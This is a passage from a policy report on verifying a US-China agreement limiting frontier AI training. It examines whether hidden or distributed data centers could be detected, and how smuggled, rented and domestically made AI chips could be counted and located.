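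Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), a group that includes Chinese and American researchers, are more cautious. They published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* through the Safe AI Forum on November 24, five days after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. They discuss how to turn broad goals for AI into specific claims that someone can check, and they describe three complementary approaches, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. Choussat and Khoja think that only political will is missing, but Shih and colleagues write that the methods "vary in maturity" and that practical arrangements acceptable to both countries will take more research and testing, as well as work with governments and companies. They also want the two countries to develop the tools in ways both can trust, which would help with the suspicion of foreign equipment that Feith expressed to the Senate.

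### What these researchers concede

Much of the hardware does not exist. Baker and colleagues expect that cheaters could get around the technical layers until engineers make substantial progress, and very little has been spent on that work. They count $4.1 million in grants in 2024 for one family of monitoring devices, and an expected $2 million to $10 million in 2025 for a broader group of hardware mechanisms. If the security features in existing chips could not be fixed, replacing 4 million H100s would cost about $120 billion.

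They also concede that inspectors would struggle to find a data center whose owners had hidden it well and prevented leaks, so they treat searches for suspicious sites as a supplement to chip tracking and information from insiders. Scher and colleagues think that large secret government facilities probably did not exist in 2025 but might appear as governments came to see AI as strategically important, which would make an agreement harder to verify the longer it was delayed.

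Distributed training makes cheating harder to detect, because a cheater could spread a run across many small sites. Chip tracking might still expose the run, but if developers learned to train powerful models on thousands of consumer devices, every method that depends on monitoring AI chips would fail. Baker and colleagues would then rely on the human layers, since such a dispersed project would probably involve many people.

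Both groups of researchers accept that better algorithms can weaken limits on chips, but they draw different conclusions. Baker and colleagues doubt that any agreement could hold back a given capability forever, because chips will become faster and more plentiful while algorithms improve. They would use verification to watch the most advanced models, so that governments could understand new dangers and prepare defenses before the technology spread. An agreement that worked for only a few years could still do that. Scher and colleagues want a halt that lasts until researchers know how to make superhuman AI safe, however long that takes, so they think limits on chips must come with limits on research.

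## Whether a large AI data center can be hidden

How hard it would be to find a secret training site depends largely on its size, and the size depends on the threshold. A training run of 10^26 FLOP would take about 29,000 H100s working for 100 days at 40 percent of their rated speed. Nvidia rates a server with eight H100s at 10.2 kilowatts (kW), or about 1.3 kW per chip, so the run would draw about 38 megawatts (MW), as much as 32,000 average American homes. A run of 10^24 FLOP, the limit in MIRI's draft treaty, would take 290 chips and draw 0.4 MW, as much as about 300 homes.

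These figures leave out cooling. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, estimates that a cluster of 16 H100s draws about 26 kW in all, which would bring the larger run to 47 MW. On the other hand, a patient cheater could do the same amount of computing with fewer chips:

| Training run | Chips for 100 days | Power without cooling | Chips for two years | Power without cooling |
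|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP | 29,000 | 38 MW | 4,000 | 5 MW |
| 10^25 FLOP | 2,900 | 3.8 MW | 400 | 0.5 MW |
| 10^24 FLOP | 290 | 0.4 MW | 40 | 0.05 MW |

Going slowly has a price, because a developer who starts later with better chips, better methods and more money may finish earlier. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, estimates the longest run worth starting with a simple formula:

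longest worthwhile run = 1 ÷ (growth rate of chip performance per dollar + growth rate of algorithmic efficiency + growth rate of spending)

At recent growth rates, the answer is about four and a half months. Under a treaty that sharply slowed all three kinds of growth, it would be about two years. A treaty that worked would therefore make small, slow secret runs more attractive than they are now.

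### What outsiders can see

Governments can look for some signs of a hidden site without the other side's help. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) calls methods that need little or no access "national technical means", a term from arms control. Satellites are the best-known example.

In *How to Catch a GPU*, a paper for the nonprofit Existential Risk Observatory, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) asked how small a site could become before such methods stopped working. They expect the search for hidden capacity to be the first part of enforcement to fail as thresholds drop. Inspectors can monitor a known chip at any threshold, but a smaller hidden site looks more like an ordinary building, and there are more ordinary buildings it could be mistaken for.

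What usually gives a data center away is its cooling equipment:

| H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling visible from above | How it compares with other buildings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Rows of cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Unusual for a building of its size |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Similar to a hospital, hotel or supermarket |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary outdoor air-conditioning units | Fits in a 12-meter container |

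A site with 10,000 H100s needs only about 2,000 square meters of floor space. Just 3 percent of American commercial buildings under 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, so a row of cooling towers beside such a small building would stand out. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a test in which software that classifies satellite images recognized every data center above 10 MW in the sample but missed all four smaller ones. They conclude that sites nobody tries to hide are mostly detectable down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents. They caution that this figure comes from a single analysis of public data and that a more thorough search might find smaller sites.

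By this standard, the 100-day run of 10^26 FLOP would be conspicuous, because it uses almost three times as many chips as the dividing line. The same run spread over two years would fall below the line, as would any run in the table at 10^25 FLOP or less. A negotiator who chose a threshold of 10^26 FLOP because satellites can see the sites it requires would be assuming that a cheater would not spread the run over a longer period.

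Satellite images can also reveal a data center under construction. Epoch AI, a research organization that catalogs large AI data centers, identifies them by their cooling equipment, backup generators and electrical substations. It uses a series of images to date when the land was cleared, the roof was built and construction ended, and it often finds the exact address in a permit. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends such images as an independent check because permits and company statements are not reliable enough on their own. A government building a secret site would presumably not publish permits or statements, so analysts would have to spot the construction without knowing where to look.

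Infrared images also show heat. SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* advertises thermal images with a resolution of 3.5 meters and claims they can reveal when a new data center starts running, often days or weeks before an announcement. Such images would help check whether a supposedly idle site is really idle. They would help less in searching a whole country, where factories, bakeries and power stations also give off heat.

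Electricity records are another source of evidence. A constant draw of 10 MW is obvious to the utility that supplies it, but smelters, paper mills, chip factories and large hospitals have similar loads, and the US government has counted 137 cryptocurrency mines, some of which use as much as 500 MW. At 0.1 MW, a data center could look much like millions of American businesses. The records are still valuable in combination with images, because they can reveal a building that looks like a warehouse but uses as much power as a small town. But inspectors can only use them if the utility cooperates, and a site that generates its own power won't appear in them.

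### Why Epoch AI has found so few of the chips

Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI had located sites housing about 15 percent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, or roughly 3 million. A hawk could take this to mean that most chips are already impossible to find.

The catalog's coverage is limited mostly because Epoch AI focuses on facilities large enough to verify from public sources. Epoch AI's *AI Data Centers* covered only 75 sites as of August 4, 2026. Its researchers work from permits, company documents and satellite pictures that anyone can obtain. Epoch AI warned that many data centers under 100 MW are less likely to be reported and could add up to a significant amount of computing power, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. The 38 MW site in the example would be one of these. Most owners of the other 85 percent are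 probably not hiding anything, and a treaty would require them to declare their sites.

An intelligence agency can also use classified satellites, intercepted messages and spies, and it would have a reason to look for smaller sites, so Epoch AI's 15 percent can't be used to infer how much an agency would miss. But because these agencies are secretive, supporters of a treaty can't show that the agencies would do much better. Koopmanschap and Barten say it is hard to estimate from public information what agencies could achieve by combining every method.

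### Underground, disguised and underwater sites

All these estimates become less favorable for detection when the owner tries to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten think that a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents would be hard to hide, but they can't rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000, a range that includes the 29,000-chip site.

A government might put the site underground and power it separately from the grid. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) points out that the reactors on some aircraft carriers can produce up to a few hundred megawatts of electricity, several times what the 29,000 chips would need. It adds that methods for detecting underground construction may not be able to distinguish a data center from any other excavation. Seismic sensors could pick up vibrations from fans and compressors, but someone would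 have to install them nearby, so they are better for confirming a suspected site than for finding one. Heat would be harder to hide, because almost all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, and an underground site would have to release tens of megawatts of it.

Disguising a data center as part of a factory may be easier than building it underground. Parshall estimated how many American industrial sites could conceal about 20,000 H100s drawing 32 MW, assuming the chips would go unnoticed if they used no more than a fifth of the host site's power. Only about fifty sites were large enough, all of them refineries, chemical complexes, steel mills and similar plants in industries that governments already document closely. Inspectors could visit every one. China has more heavy industry, so its list would probably be longer, but still short enough for determined inspectors to check.

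The seabed has attracted attention as a hiding place because seawater would cool the hardware. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) reviews the few underwater data centers that companies have built, compares their construction with that of data centers on land, and makes rough calculations for a training site with 100,000 H100-equivalents. Such a site would draw 150 to 200 MW. The best-known underwater data center, a sealed steel capsule that Microsoft ran off Orkney from 2018 to 2020, held 864 servers and drew 0.24 MW.

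Teague and colleagues found that submarine cables could easily power an underwater data center. Repairs would be the main difficulty. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, the run suffered 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. At the same rate per chip, 100,000 chips would have one about every half hour. On land, technicians can often fix the problem by unplugging a connector or cleaning a cable, but with present underwater designs, an operator has to raise the whole capsule. A government could install a lot of spare equipment instead of making repairs, and accept that the run would be slow and expensive.

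Once such a site was running, satellites would be unlikely to detect its heat. The calculation is:

temperature rise = heat output ÷ (heat capacity of seawater per cubic meter × speed of the current × width of the site × depth of the water that mixes)

Even with 200 MW of heat and assumptions that favor detection, a current of 0.17 meters per second would limit the warming of the sea surface to 0.3 °C, which is within natural variation. In almost still water, the surface might warm by 0.7 to 2.4 °C, which would be much easier to detect. Microphones might pick up the hum of the transformers, but probably only from within 5 to 20 kilometers, which usually means inside the other country's territorial waters. Ships and wind farms also hum at the same frequency.

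Building a data center on the seabed would be much more visible. Only about 60 ships in the world can lay submarine cables, perhaps 20 to 30 of them can handle heavy power cables, and satellites can track them. Few shipyards can build the pressure vessels. Repair ships would also keep returning to the same spot. These signs would not help if the builders had finished before the treaty began, and a cable for a wind farm might look the same. Teague and colleagues nevertheless consider the seabed a less likely route than an underground site or an ordinary-looking industrial building, where deliveries and repairs attract little notice. For opponents of a treaty, the industrial building is a more realistic example of evasion.

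### Purchases, staff and inspections

A building can hide chips from a satellite, but somebody still has to buy, install and maintain them. At the prices in Rahman's paper, 29,000 H100s with their servers and network would cost about $1.5 billion. A government that could pay for them would still have to find a supplier. Data centers also need many specialized components besides AI chips, so Baker and colleagues suggest that suppliers' public statements and private records could help expose an undeclared site.

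At the rate Meta reported, a run on 29,000 chips would have about 14 unexpected interruptions a day, so the site would need technicians around the clock. It would also need electricians, guards and the researchers in charge of the run, and any of these people could reveal the site. Scher and Thiergart rate human sources, including spies, whistleblowers and interviews by international inspectors, as highly feasible and available in less than a year. But a smaller site employs fewer people, so human sources become less useful at the same low thresholds at which satellite detection fails.

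None of these signs proves much by itself. A strange power load or a rumor from an electrician would give inspectors a reason to visit, and the visit would settle the matter. Baker and colleagues also recommend checking new data centers during construction to make sure they contain no hidden rooms for undeclared chips. A treaty would have to guarantee inspectors prompt access, since a government could use a long delay to remove the evidence. If the government refused access, the other side would grow more suspicious without learning what was in the building.

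### Distributed training

A cheater might avoid having a large site by splitting the training run among many small ones. In conventional training, all the chips work on one copy of the model and exchange results after every batch of data, which requires very fast connections. In DiLoCo, a method Google researchers introduced in 2023, each site trains its own copy for, say, 50 steps before the sites combine their changes, so they communicate only a fiftieth as often.

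The method wastes some of the computing. The copies drift apart between exchanges, which Rahman estimates would waste about 9 percent for a model with 250 billion parameters and 50 steps between exchanges. Combining many copies that have learned from different data can waste more, from 10 to 85 percent. Small sites also have little memory, and each has to hold a whole copy of the model, so the developer may have to train a smaller model on more data than would be ideal.

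Developers have already trained respectable models over the internet. The largest published run of this type that Rahman found used 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP to train Covenant-72B, a 72.7-billion-parameter model. The chips spent 94.5 percent of the time computing rather than waiting for data, and the model matched the quality of Meta's 2023 model Llama-2-70B. The run used about half the computation that MIRI's draft treaty would allow, and about a two-hundredth of 10^26 FLOP. *Agora* (2026) describes another such system, which computers can join or leave during the run. When the system was busiest, the typical computer spent more time computing than waiting for data. Judging by the reported speed, the whole network had about as much computing power as 40 H100s running at their full rated speed.

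For larger runs, the only evidence comes from simulations. Rahman, who works at MIRI, tested the institute's draft treaty by simulating training across sites with no more than 16 H100-equivalents each, the largest cluster the treaty would leave unmonitored. The simulations assumed ordinary internet connections of 100 megabits per second and allowed up to two years for training. Two sites, with $1.6 million of hardware in total, could exceed 10^24 FLOP. A run of 10^25 FLOP would take 34 sites and $31 million, and one of 10^26 would take 4,706 sites and $3.8 billion. Because the sites have limited memory, the 10^26 run would produce a model only as good as one a single well-designed data center could train with about 2 × 10^25 FLOP.

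The hardware cost depends heavily on the speed of the connection between the sites. At 10 megabits per second, the hardware for a run of 10^25 FLOP would cost $2.8 billion instead of $31 million, and at 1,000 megabits per second it would cost $13 million. Rahman doesn't think governments could exploit this by limiting bandwidth, because a fast connection costs almost nothing compared with the chips and too many other people need one.

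Parshall used a modified version of the same simulator with the faster connection and found that about 300 sites would be enough for 10^26 FLOP, or 130 if they had more memory. At Rahman's prices, the hardware for 300 sites would cost about $240 million. The two estimates for the same run differ by more than a factor of ten. Neither is very reliable, because the simulator's main assumptions come from experiments with at most 16 copies and 16 billion parameters. By either estimate, though, a determined company, let alone a government, could afford to exceed thresholds that people have seriously proposed.

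Satellites are no help in finding such small sites. In a paper for the Canary Institute, Parshall examines whether the electricity grid could reveal them. A cluster of 16 H100s uses about 20 times as much power as an average American home, day and night, whereas most businesses close in the evening. Of 796 buildings with an average measured load above 50 kW, Parshall found only six that used power almost as steadily as a training cluster would. Utilities have found similar loads before. In British Columbia, cannabis growers were stealing electricity at about 4,000 sites, each of which used 20 to 40 kW by Parshall's estimate. The utility eventually cut the theft by more than 80 percent by comparing the power it sent out with the power its meters recorded.

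A cheater could defeat this method by placing each cluster behind the meter of a larger business. Inspectors would then have to visit possible hosts at random. If k of N possible hosts conceal a cluster and inspectors visit n of them, the chance of finding at least one is about:

1 − (1 − n/N)^k

Parshall counts about 235,000 American sites that could conceal 16 H100s. If 131 of them held clusters, inspectors would need about 5,300 visits over two years for a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. That is about 2,650 visits a year, compared with the roughly 30,000 inspections the US workplace safety agency conducts annually. A run of 10^25 FLOP needs only 13 clusters, so the same chance of detection would take 24,000 visits a year. Two clusters can exceed MIRI's limit, and for these the same formula gives about 90,000 visits a year. A very large run spread across small sites is therefore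 much easier to detect than a run just above a low threshold, which needs only a few sites.

Parshall assumes that nobody falsifies the grid data, that the clusters don't generate their own power, and that inspectors never overlook a cluster. The resulting numbers suit a government looking for a rogue company at home. State-owned companies run China's grid, so if the Chinese government were the one cheating, it could have them falsify the data. American inspectors would need their own meters or some other way to check the figures. Random visits would still work without grid data, as long as the Chinese government couldn't learn of them in advance and move the chips.

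Rahman sees more promise in tracking chips, protecting whistleblowers and limiting the memory as well as the speed of unmonitored clusters. Distributed training wastes computing power, so it needs more chips than training at a single site, and a good chip registry would make the extra chips harder to obtain. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* concludes that a combination of methods would make it "highly unlikely" that anyone could keep such an operation secret.

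### How soon a secret project would be found

To stop a secret training run, inspectors have to find a site before the model is finished. Few researchers have estimated how long a search would take, but Parshall's figures allow a rough calculation for the American case. If inspectors made 2,650 random visits a year, they would have about a one in three chance of finding at least one of the 131 clusters within 100 days, and an even chance after five or six months. The run would take two years, so inspectors would probably interrupt it well before the end. Finding one cluster would show that somebody was cheating, but it would not immediately reveal the other 130.

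In *AI 2040*, a scenario by forecasters at the AI Futures Project, the United States and China agree to supervise AI development together. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, whose author wrote a small part of the scenario, the forecasters estimate that the two governments could locate 98.5 percent of existing chips. They think a country that hid the other 1.5 percent would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage from them.

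This is less reassuring for a cap on training runs than it sounds. Epoch AI counted 20.2 million chips, and 1.5 percent of them is about 300,000, ten times the 29,000 in the example. Working together at one site, they could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in about ten days. The decade in the forecast is the time a cheater would need to win the contest with far fewer chips than everyone else. The cheater could break a cap of 10^26 FLOP many times before then.

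## Smuggled, rented and uncounted chips

Even if inspectors can't find a secret data center, they may notice that its chips are missing from the count. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* puts more trust in tracking chips than in searching for buildings, partly because a count works as well against many small sites as against one large one. Hawks reply that the United States has already tried to control where its chips go and lost hundreds of thousands of them.

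### How chip accounting works

The count begins at the factory. A chipmaker's production records show how many chips of each model it finished. Inspectors can test those records against the materials that went in, such as silicon wafers and the stacks of fast memory that sit beside each AI chip. Sales and shipping records then show who received the chips. Each government declares the chips it holds and where they are, and inspectors visit some of the declared sites to compare serial numbers with the list. Subtraction gives the unexplained remainder:

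unexplained remainder = chips made + chips imported − chips exported − chips scrapped − declared chips that pass inspection

Inspectors can check a site's list of chips by examining a random sample. If 5 percent of the listed chips were missing, a sample of 60 would have a 95 percent chance of including at least one of them. If only 0.5 percent were missing, the sample would have to be about 600 for the same chance. But sampling can only reveal that listed chips are missing. To find chips that nobody declared, inspectors need other methods.

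A remainder can also have innocent causes. Chips wait in customs warehouses, and owners throw out broken ones without reporting it. Nuclear inspectors also find gaps in their counts, because some plutonium sticks to the inside of pipes. They call the gap "material unaccounted for" and worry when it is big enough for a bomb or keeps growing.

### How small an error matters

China's stock provides a worked example. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had taken 660,000 H100-equivalents to China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's total, so the total was about 2 million. A training run of 10^26 FLOP takes 29,000 H100s for 100 days, or 2.9 million chip-days. Therefore:

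time for one run = 2.9 million chip-days ÷ (total stock × share the count misses)

| Share missed | Uncounted H100-equivalents | Time for 10^26 FLOP | Time for 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2,000 | 4 years | 5 months |
| 1% | 20,000 | 5 months | 2 weeks |
| 5% | 100,000 | 1 month | 3 days |
| 15% | 300,000 | 10 days | 1 day |

Rahman thought two years was the longest worthwhile run under a strict treaty. To rule out a run of 10^26 FLOP over that time, the count could miss at most 4,000 chips, or 0.2 percent of the stock. At a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, it could miss only 0.02 percent. The percentage it could miss also shrinks as the stock grows, because a cheater still needs the same number of chips.

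This is a worst case, because it assumes that every uncounted chip works and belongs to the same cheater. Five thousand chips scattered among repair shops and bankrupt startups could not be used together to train a model. Still, chip accounting alone is unlikely to reach such accuracy, so it would also need the other layers of verification.

Public estimates are far less accurate. In April 2026 Epoch AI corrected its figures for chip ownership because it had in effect counted some of Oracle's chips twice, inflating the total by about 1 million H100-equivalents, or 5 percent. That many chips could complete more than thirty runs of 10^26 FLOP at once. An inspector with access to Oracle's books should not make the same error.

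### How many chips smugglers have taken to China

In an early study, the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, extrapolated from known cases and estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips to China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000 (CNAS 2025). At the median, smuggled chips would have provided about 10 percent of the training capacity China acquired that year, though the share could have been anywhere from 1 to 40 percent.

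Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) is more detailed. The median in the worked example comes from it, as does the range that Feith gave the Senate, a 90 percent confidence interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents. The paper estimates the number from both ends of the smuggling route.

The export-side estimate starts with diversions publicly alleged in indictments and news reports, which total about 280,000 H100-equivalents. It subtracts for allegations that may be false and chips that may never have reached China, then adds an allowance for undetected smuggling. The resulting median is 530,000.

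In China, where selling the chips is legal, dealers have to advertise to find customers. The researchers multiplied the likely number of dealers by the number of chips each sold, then added an allowance for buyers who arranged their own smuggling. This gave a median estimate of 700,000 chips. They then combined this distribution with the one from the export side, giving the export side more weight.

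The two results agree fairly well, but journalists supplied much of the evidence for both. The export-side figure also depends heavily on a guess about what share of smuggling is discovered. Epoch AI assumed about a quarter, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, and allowed for a range of 10 to 80 percent.

The other estimates also provide little independent support. Aqib Zakaria of ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology, started from the CNAS figure for 2024 to estimate a total of 452,000 H100-equivalents through 2025. Epoch AI reused part of the CNAS model, and its total is higher partly because it assumes smugglers switched to newer, faster chips in 2025.

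Customs records provide a more independent check. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Smuggled AI chips could explain the gap of more than $3 billion, though misclassified goods might account for some of it.

None of these methods reliably shows which developers ended up with the chips. That question also matters in the dispute over the chips that the Chinese company DeepSeek allegedly has.

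### The Supermicro and Megaspeed cases

Two cases account for almost 90 percent of the computing power on Epoch AI's list of alleged diversions. In March 2026 the US Justice Department announced charges accusing employees of Supermicro, an American server maker, of sending $2.5 billion worth of servers containing Nvidia chips to a front company that passed them on to China. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, said this would be the largest export control violation in American history, according to the Washington Examiner's *The US-China AI war heats up* (2026).

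The indictment says explicitly that servers worth $510 million reached China in April and May 2025. Based on other passages, Epoch AI assumes that at least half of the $2.5 billion worth of servers arrived. Prosecutors allege that the front company had no room to store or use so many servers. Anyone who compared its purchases with its floor space could have seen the mismatch. The Commerce Department put a hold on its shipments long before the charges became public.

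In the other case, Megaspeed, many chips remain unaccounted for. This Singapore cloud company imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025, according to reporting that Epoch AI cites. When Nvidia checked Megaspeed's sites, it cataloged equipment equivalent to about 86,000. The other 50,000, mostly from Nvidia's recent Blackwell generation, would equal about 111,000 H100s and could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in less than a month. Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none of them are in China.

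Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, testified about Megaspeed to the Senate Banking Committee on December 3, 2026. AP's *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) reports that Nvidia had found no proof of smuggling by Megaspeed but was still investigating, as was the Justice Department. Huang said data centers often keep new servers in boxes for weeks or months. Nvidia came to suspect that Megaspeed did not want all the boxes inspected, and Nvidia's top lawyer put Megaspeed on a no-sale list.

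*Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that Huang did concede that other people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China, and expressed regret about it. He blamed a supply chain too complicated to track, in which the diversion happens somewhere among "our customers' customers' customer". But Nvidia had tracked the Megaspeed chips far enough to notice a gap. It had no power to make Megaspeed open the boxes, and a treaty would have to give its inspectors that power.

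### Chips that Chinese companies rent abroad

The smuggling estimates leave out the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, which was generally legal until November 2026. Nobody has published a firm figure for how many they rent. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* gives an upper bound of about 9 million H100-equivalents, the number available to rent out of approximately 20 million sold from 2022 through 2025. Chinese customers surely used only part of this, but a third of 1 percent of the rentable chips could complete a 10^26 FLOP run in 100 days.

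On November 16, 2026, the Commerce Department announced a rule to close this gap. An overseas data center now needs an American license to supply more than 12 million points of processing performance to companies headquartered in China (Faisal, 2026, *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs*). Data centers already above the limit have until February 17, 2027 to comply. If the points are on the scale that American export rules normally use, where an H100 scores about 15,800, the limit is roughly 760 H100s. A cluster that size would need ten years for a run of 10^26 FLOP, but only about a year for 10^25. For the rule to work, the department would also have to add up what each customer rents from different providers.

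To do so, it would need to know who the customers are. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* recommends a know-your-customer scheme, like the checks banks run on people opening accounts. Nvidia has reportedly begun asking neoclouds, companies that buy AI chips and rent them out, for their customer lists before it allocates chips to them.

Rented chips should be easier to account for than smuggled ones because their owner is usually a legitimate business with invoices and usage logs. But a treaty would need the countries that host the data centers to share those records, and China could reasonably ask for the same information about what American companies rent.

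### Chips made in China

Foreign sales records also miss the chips that Chinese companies make for themselves. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* cites reports that Huawei made 200,000 of its Ascend 910B chips in 2024, when Nvidia legally delivered about a million chips to China. American officials estimated that Huawei could make no more than about 200,000 advanced AI chips in 2025. These counts overstate Huawei's strength, because its chips are much slower than Nvidia's best. McGuire puts Huawei's output of computing power at about 2 percent of the American level, the top of the 1 to 2 percent range that Feith cited for 2026.

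The difference between 1 and 2 percent hardly affects which country leads in AI, but it matters a great deal to an inspector. A B300 does the work of roughly two and a half H100s, so the estimate Feith cited runs from about 150,000 to 400,000 H100-equivalents a year. The gap between those figures, about 250,000 H100-equivalents, would alone be enough for eight simultaneous 100-day training runs of 10^26 FLOP each.

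Outsiders can narrow the range somewhat. Chinese factories still use foreign chipmaking machines, so sales records for those machines give a rough upper limit on what the factories can produce. China also seems to be short of the fast memory that AI chips need, so an estimate of its memory supply gives an upper limit on how many finished chips it could have assembled. Both methods will become less useful as China makes more of its own machines and memory.

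Some chips designed in China have been ordered from foreign factories under false names. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, Huawei allegedly used front companies to obtain more than 2 million chips from TSMC. Presumably TSMC knew how many chips it had made but not who the real customer was. Its records would then have been accurate for world production but wrong about China's share, which is the figure an American verifier would need.

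### Checking where a chip is

Once inspectors have counted a chip, they need to know that it stays where it belongs. The most developed form of location verification uses "landmark" servers in known, trusted places. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes how it works. A landmark sends the chip a signal, the chip proves its identity with a secret key stored in its hardware, and the landmark measures how long the reply takes. Since no signal travels faster than light, the delay sets a limit on how far away the chip can be:

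maximum distance = speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

A chip that answers a server in Singapore within 2 milliseconds must be less than 300 kilometers away. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometers from Singapore, would need at least 17 milliseconds. A slow network can make a chip seem farther away than it is but never closer. GPS would be a poor substitute because people can fake its signals and data center walls often block them, according to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* Engineers have demonstrated the timing method on H100s.

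Its main security weakness is that anyone who extracted the key could make the chip appear to be somewhere else. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes hardware with stronger physical protection for the key. In one version, the chip would measure its own position and prove only that it was inside a permitted area, which would reveal less to the other country.

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) says location verification is accurate to about 20 miles at best and can't show who is using a chip, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). *5G CATS* (2026) says existing schemes only report where a chip is and leave enforcement to others. A chip that stops responding might be in China, or it might be broken or switched off, so someone still has to check in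 person.

Accuracy to within 20 miles is enough to tell whether a chip is in Malaysia or China, which is what export controls require. A treaty with China would require more precision, because chips in China would be there legally and the verifier would want to know whether they were in the declared building or in another one across town. A landmark very close to the chips could locate them much more precisely, but China would have to allow such landmarks at its data centers, and Huawei would have to build secure keys into its own chips.

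### The Chip Security Act and Nvidia's tool

In March 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously passed the Chip Security Act, the anti-smuggling bill that Feith supports (*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, 2026). That version let the Commerce Department choose among several methods, including periodic audits, and gave it up to a year to impose a requirement. It did not require timed signals, although the bill is known as a tracking law. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) objects that the bill does not require inspections to be random or at very short notice. Gregory Allen told the House science committee in 2025 that some smugglers had learned of inspections in advance and deceived the inspectors about which servers they had.

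The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and cosponsor, said that Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that they could track the chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

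Faisal (2026) reported in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that congressional leaders agreed in early December to attach the act and two other chip bills to the annual defense bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Shepardson and Freifeld (2026) reported in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* that the text released on December 8 would require businesses to track their chips, ban exports of Blackwell chips to China for 18 months, and require licenses for remote access. The House could vote within days, but the bill was not yet law.

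Nvidia has moved ahead of Congress, saying on November 30 that it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, its software for verifying a chip's identity and location. The tool covers more than 100,000 chips, which is not many given that Megaspeed alone imported at least 136,000. Nvidia gave no date for the requirement and did not say what would happen to companies that refused. The tool relies on signed reports that reportedly work only on Blackwell and the newer Vera Rubin chips, which would leave out the H100s that make up much of the older stock.

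### Counting chips already sold

New rules would help most with chips that have not yet left the factory. For older chips, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that governments declare what they have, let inspectors count it, and then install cameras to make sure it stays in place. This could begin at once, without new technology. In the United States, it would probably account for most existing chips fairly quickly, because large companies own so many of them and keep records of what they paid.

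China's smuggled chips would be much harder to count. If the two largest cases cover most of the smuggling, investigators could trace much of it through the records of a few intermediaries. But large diversions may just be the easiest to discover. Reporters have also found dozens of small Chinese dealers, one of whom described customers ordering 200 or 300 chips at a time. Many of those sales probably left no records that an inspector would trust.

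A treaty could offer an amnesty for smuggled chips so that their owners had no reason to hide them. That would help with private companies but not with a government that wanted to keep a secret reserve. The range of Epoch AI's smuggling estimate alone spans more than half of China's estimated stock, whereas a cap of 10^26 FLOP could tolerate an error of only 0.2 percent. American intelligence agencies may know more, but their estimates would have to be vastly more precise to come within that margin.

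The problem of uncounted chips would ease somewhat over time if inspectors tracked every new chip from the day an agreement began. The uncounted stock would stop growing and would shrink as old chips failed.

### Was tracking ever really tried?

Hawks can cite this record as proof that tracking fails, since the United States restricted the chips and prosecuted offenders, yet China still got a large share of its chips despite those efforts. In *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, a commentary for the conservative Heritage Foundation, Dorsey (2026) says of the most advanced chips that "we have no idea where they go". Dorsey still recommends tracking them more closely, as do Dodge and Hochberg.

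On the other reading, the United States never seriously enforced its controls. No law required the chips to report their location. Andrew Lohn of CSET told a congressional commission that the agency responsible for enforcement had too little money (Lohn (2026), in *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*). The Senate did not pass a bill to reward people who report chip smuggling until May 2026 (Office of Sen. Mark Warner (2026), *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China*).

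The second reading explains the scale of the smuggling better. A front company that bought far more servers than it could house was not well hidden. But even enforcement that stopped nine-tenths of the smuggling would not be enough for a treaty. The remaining tenth, using Epoch AI's median estimate, would be 66,000 H100-equivalents, enough for two training runs of 10^26 FLOP at once.

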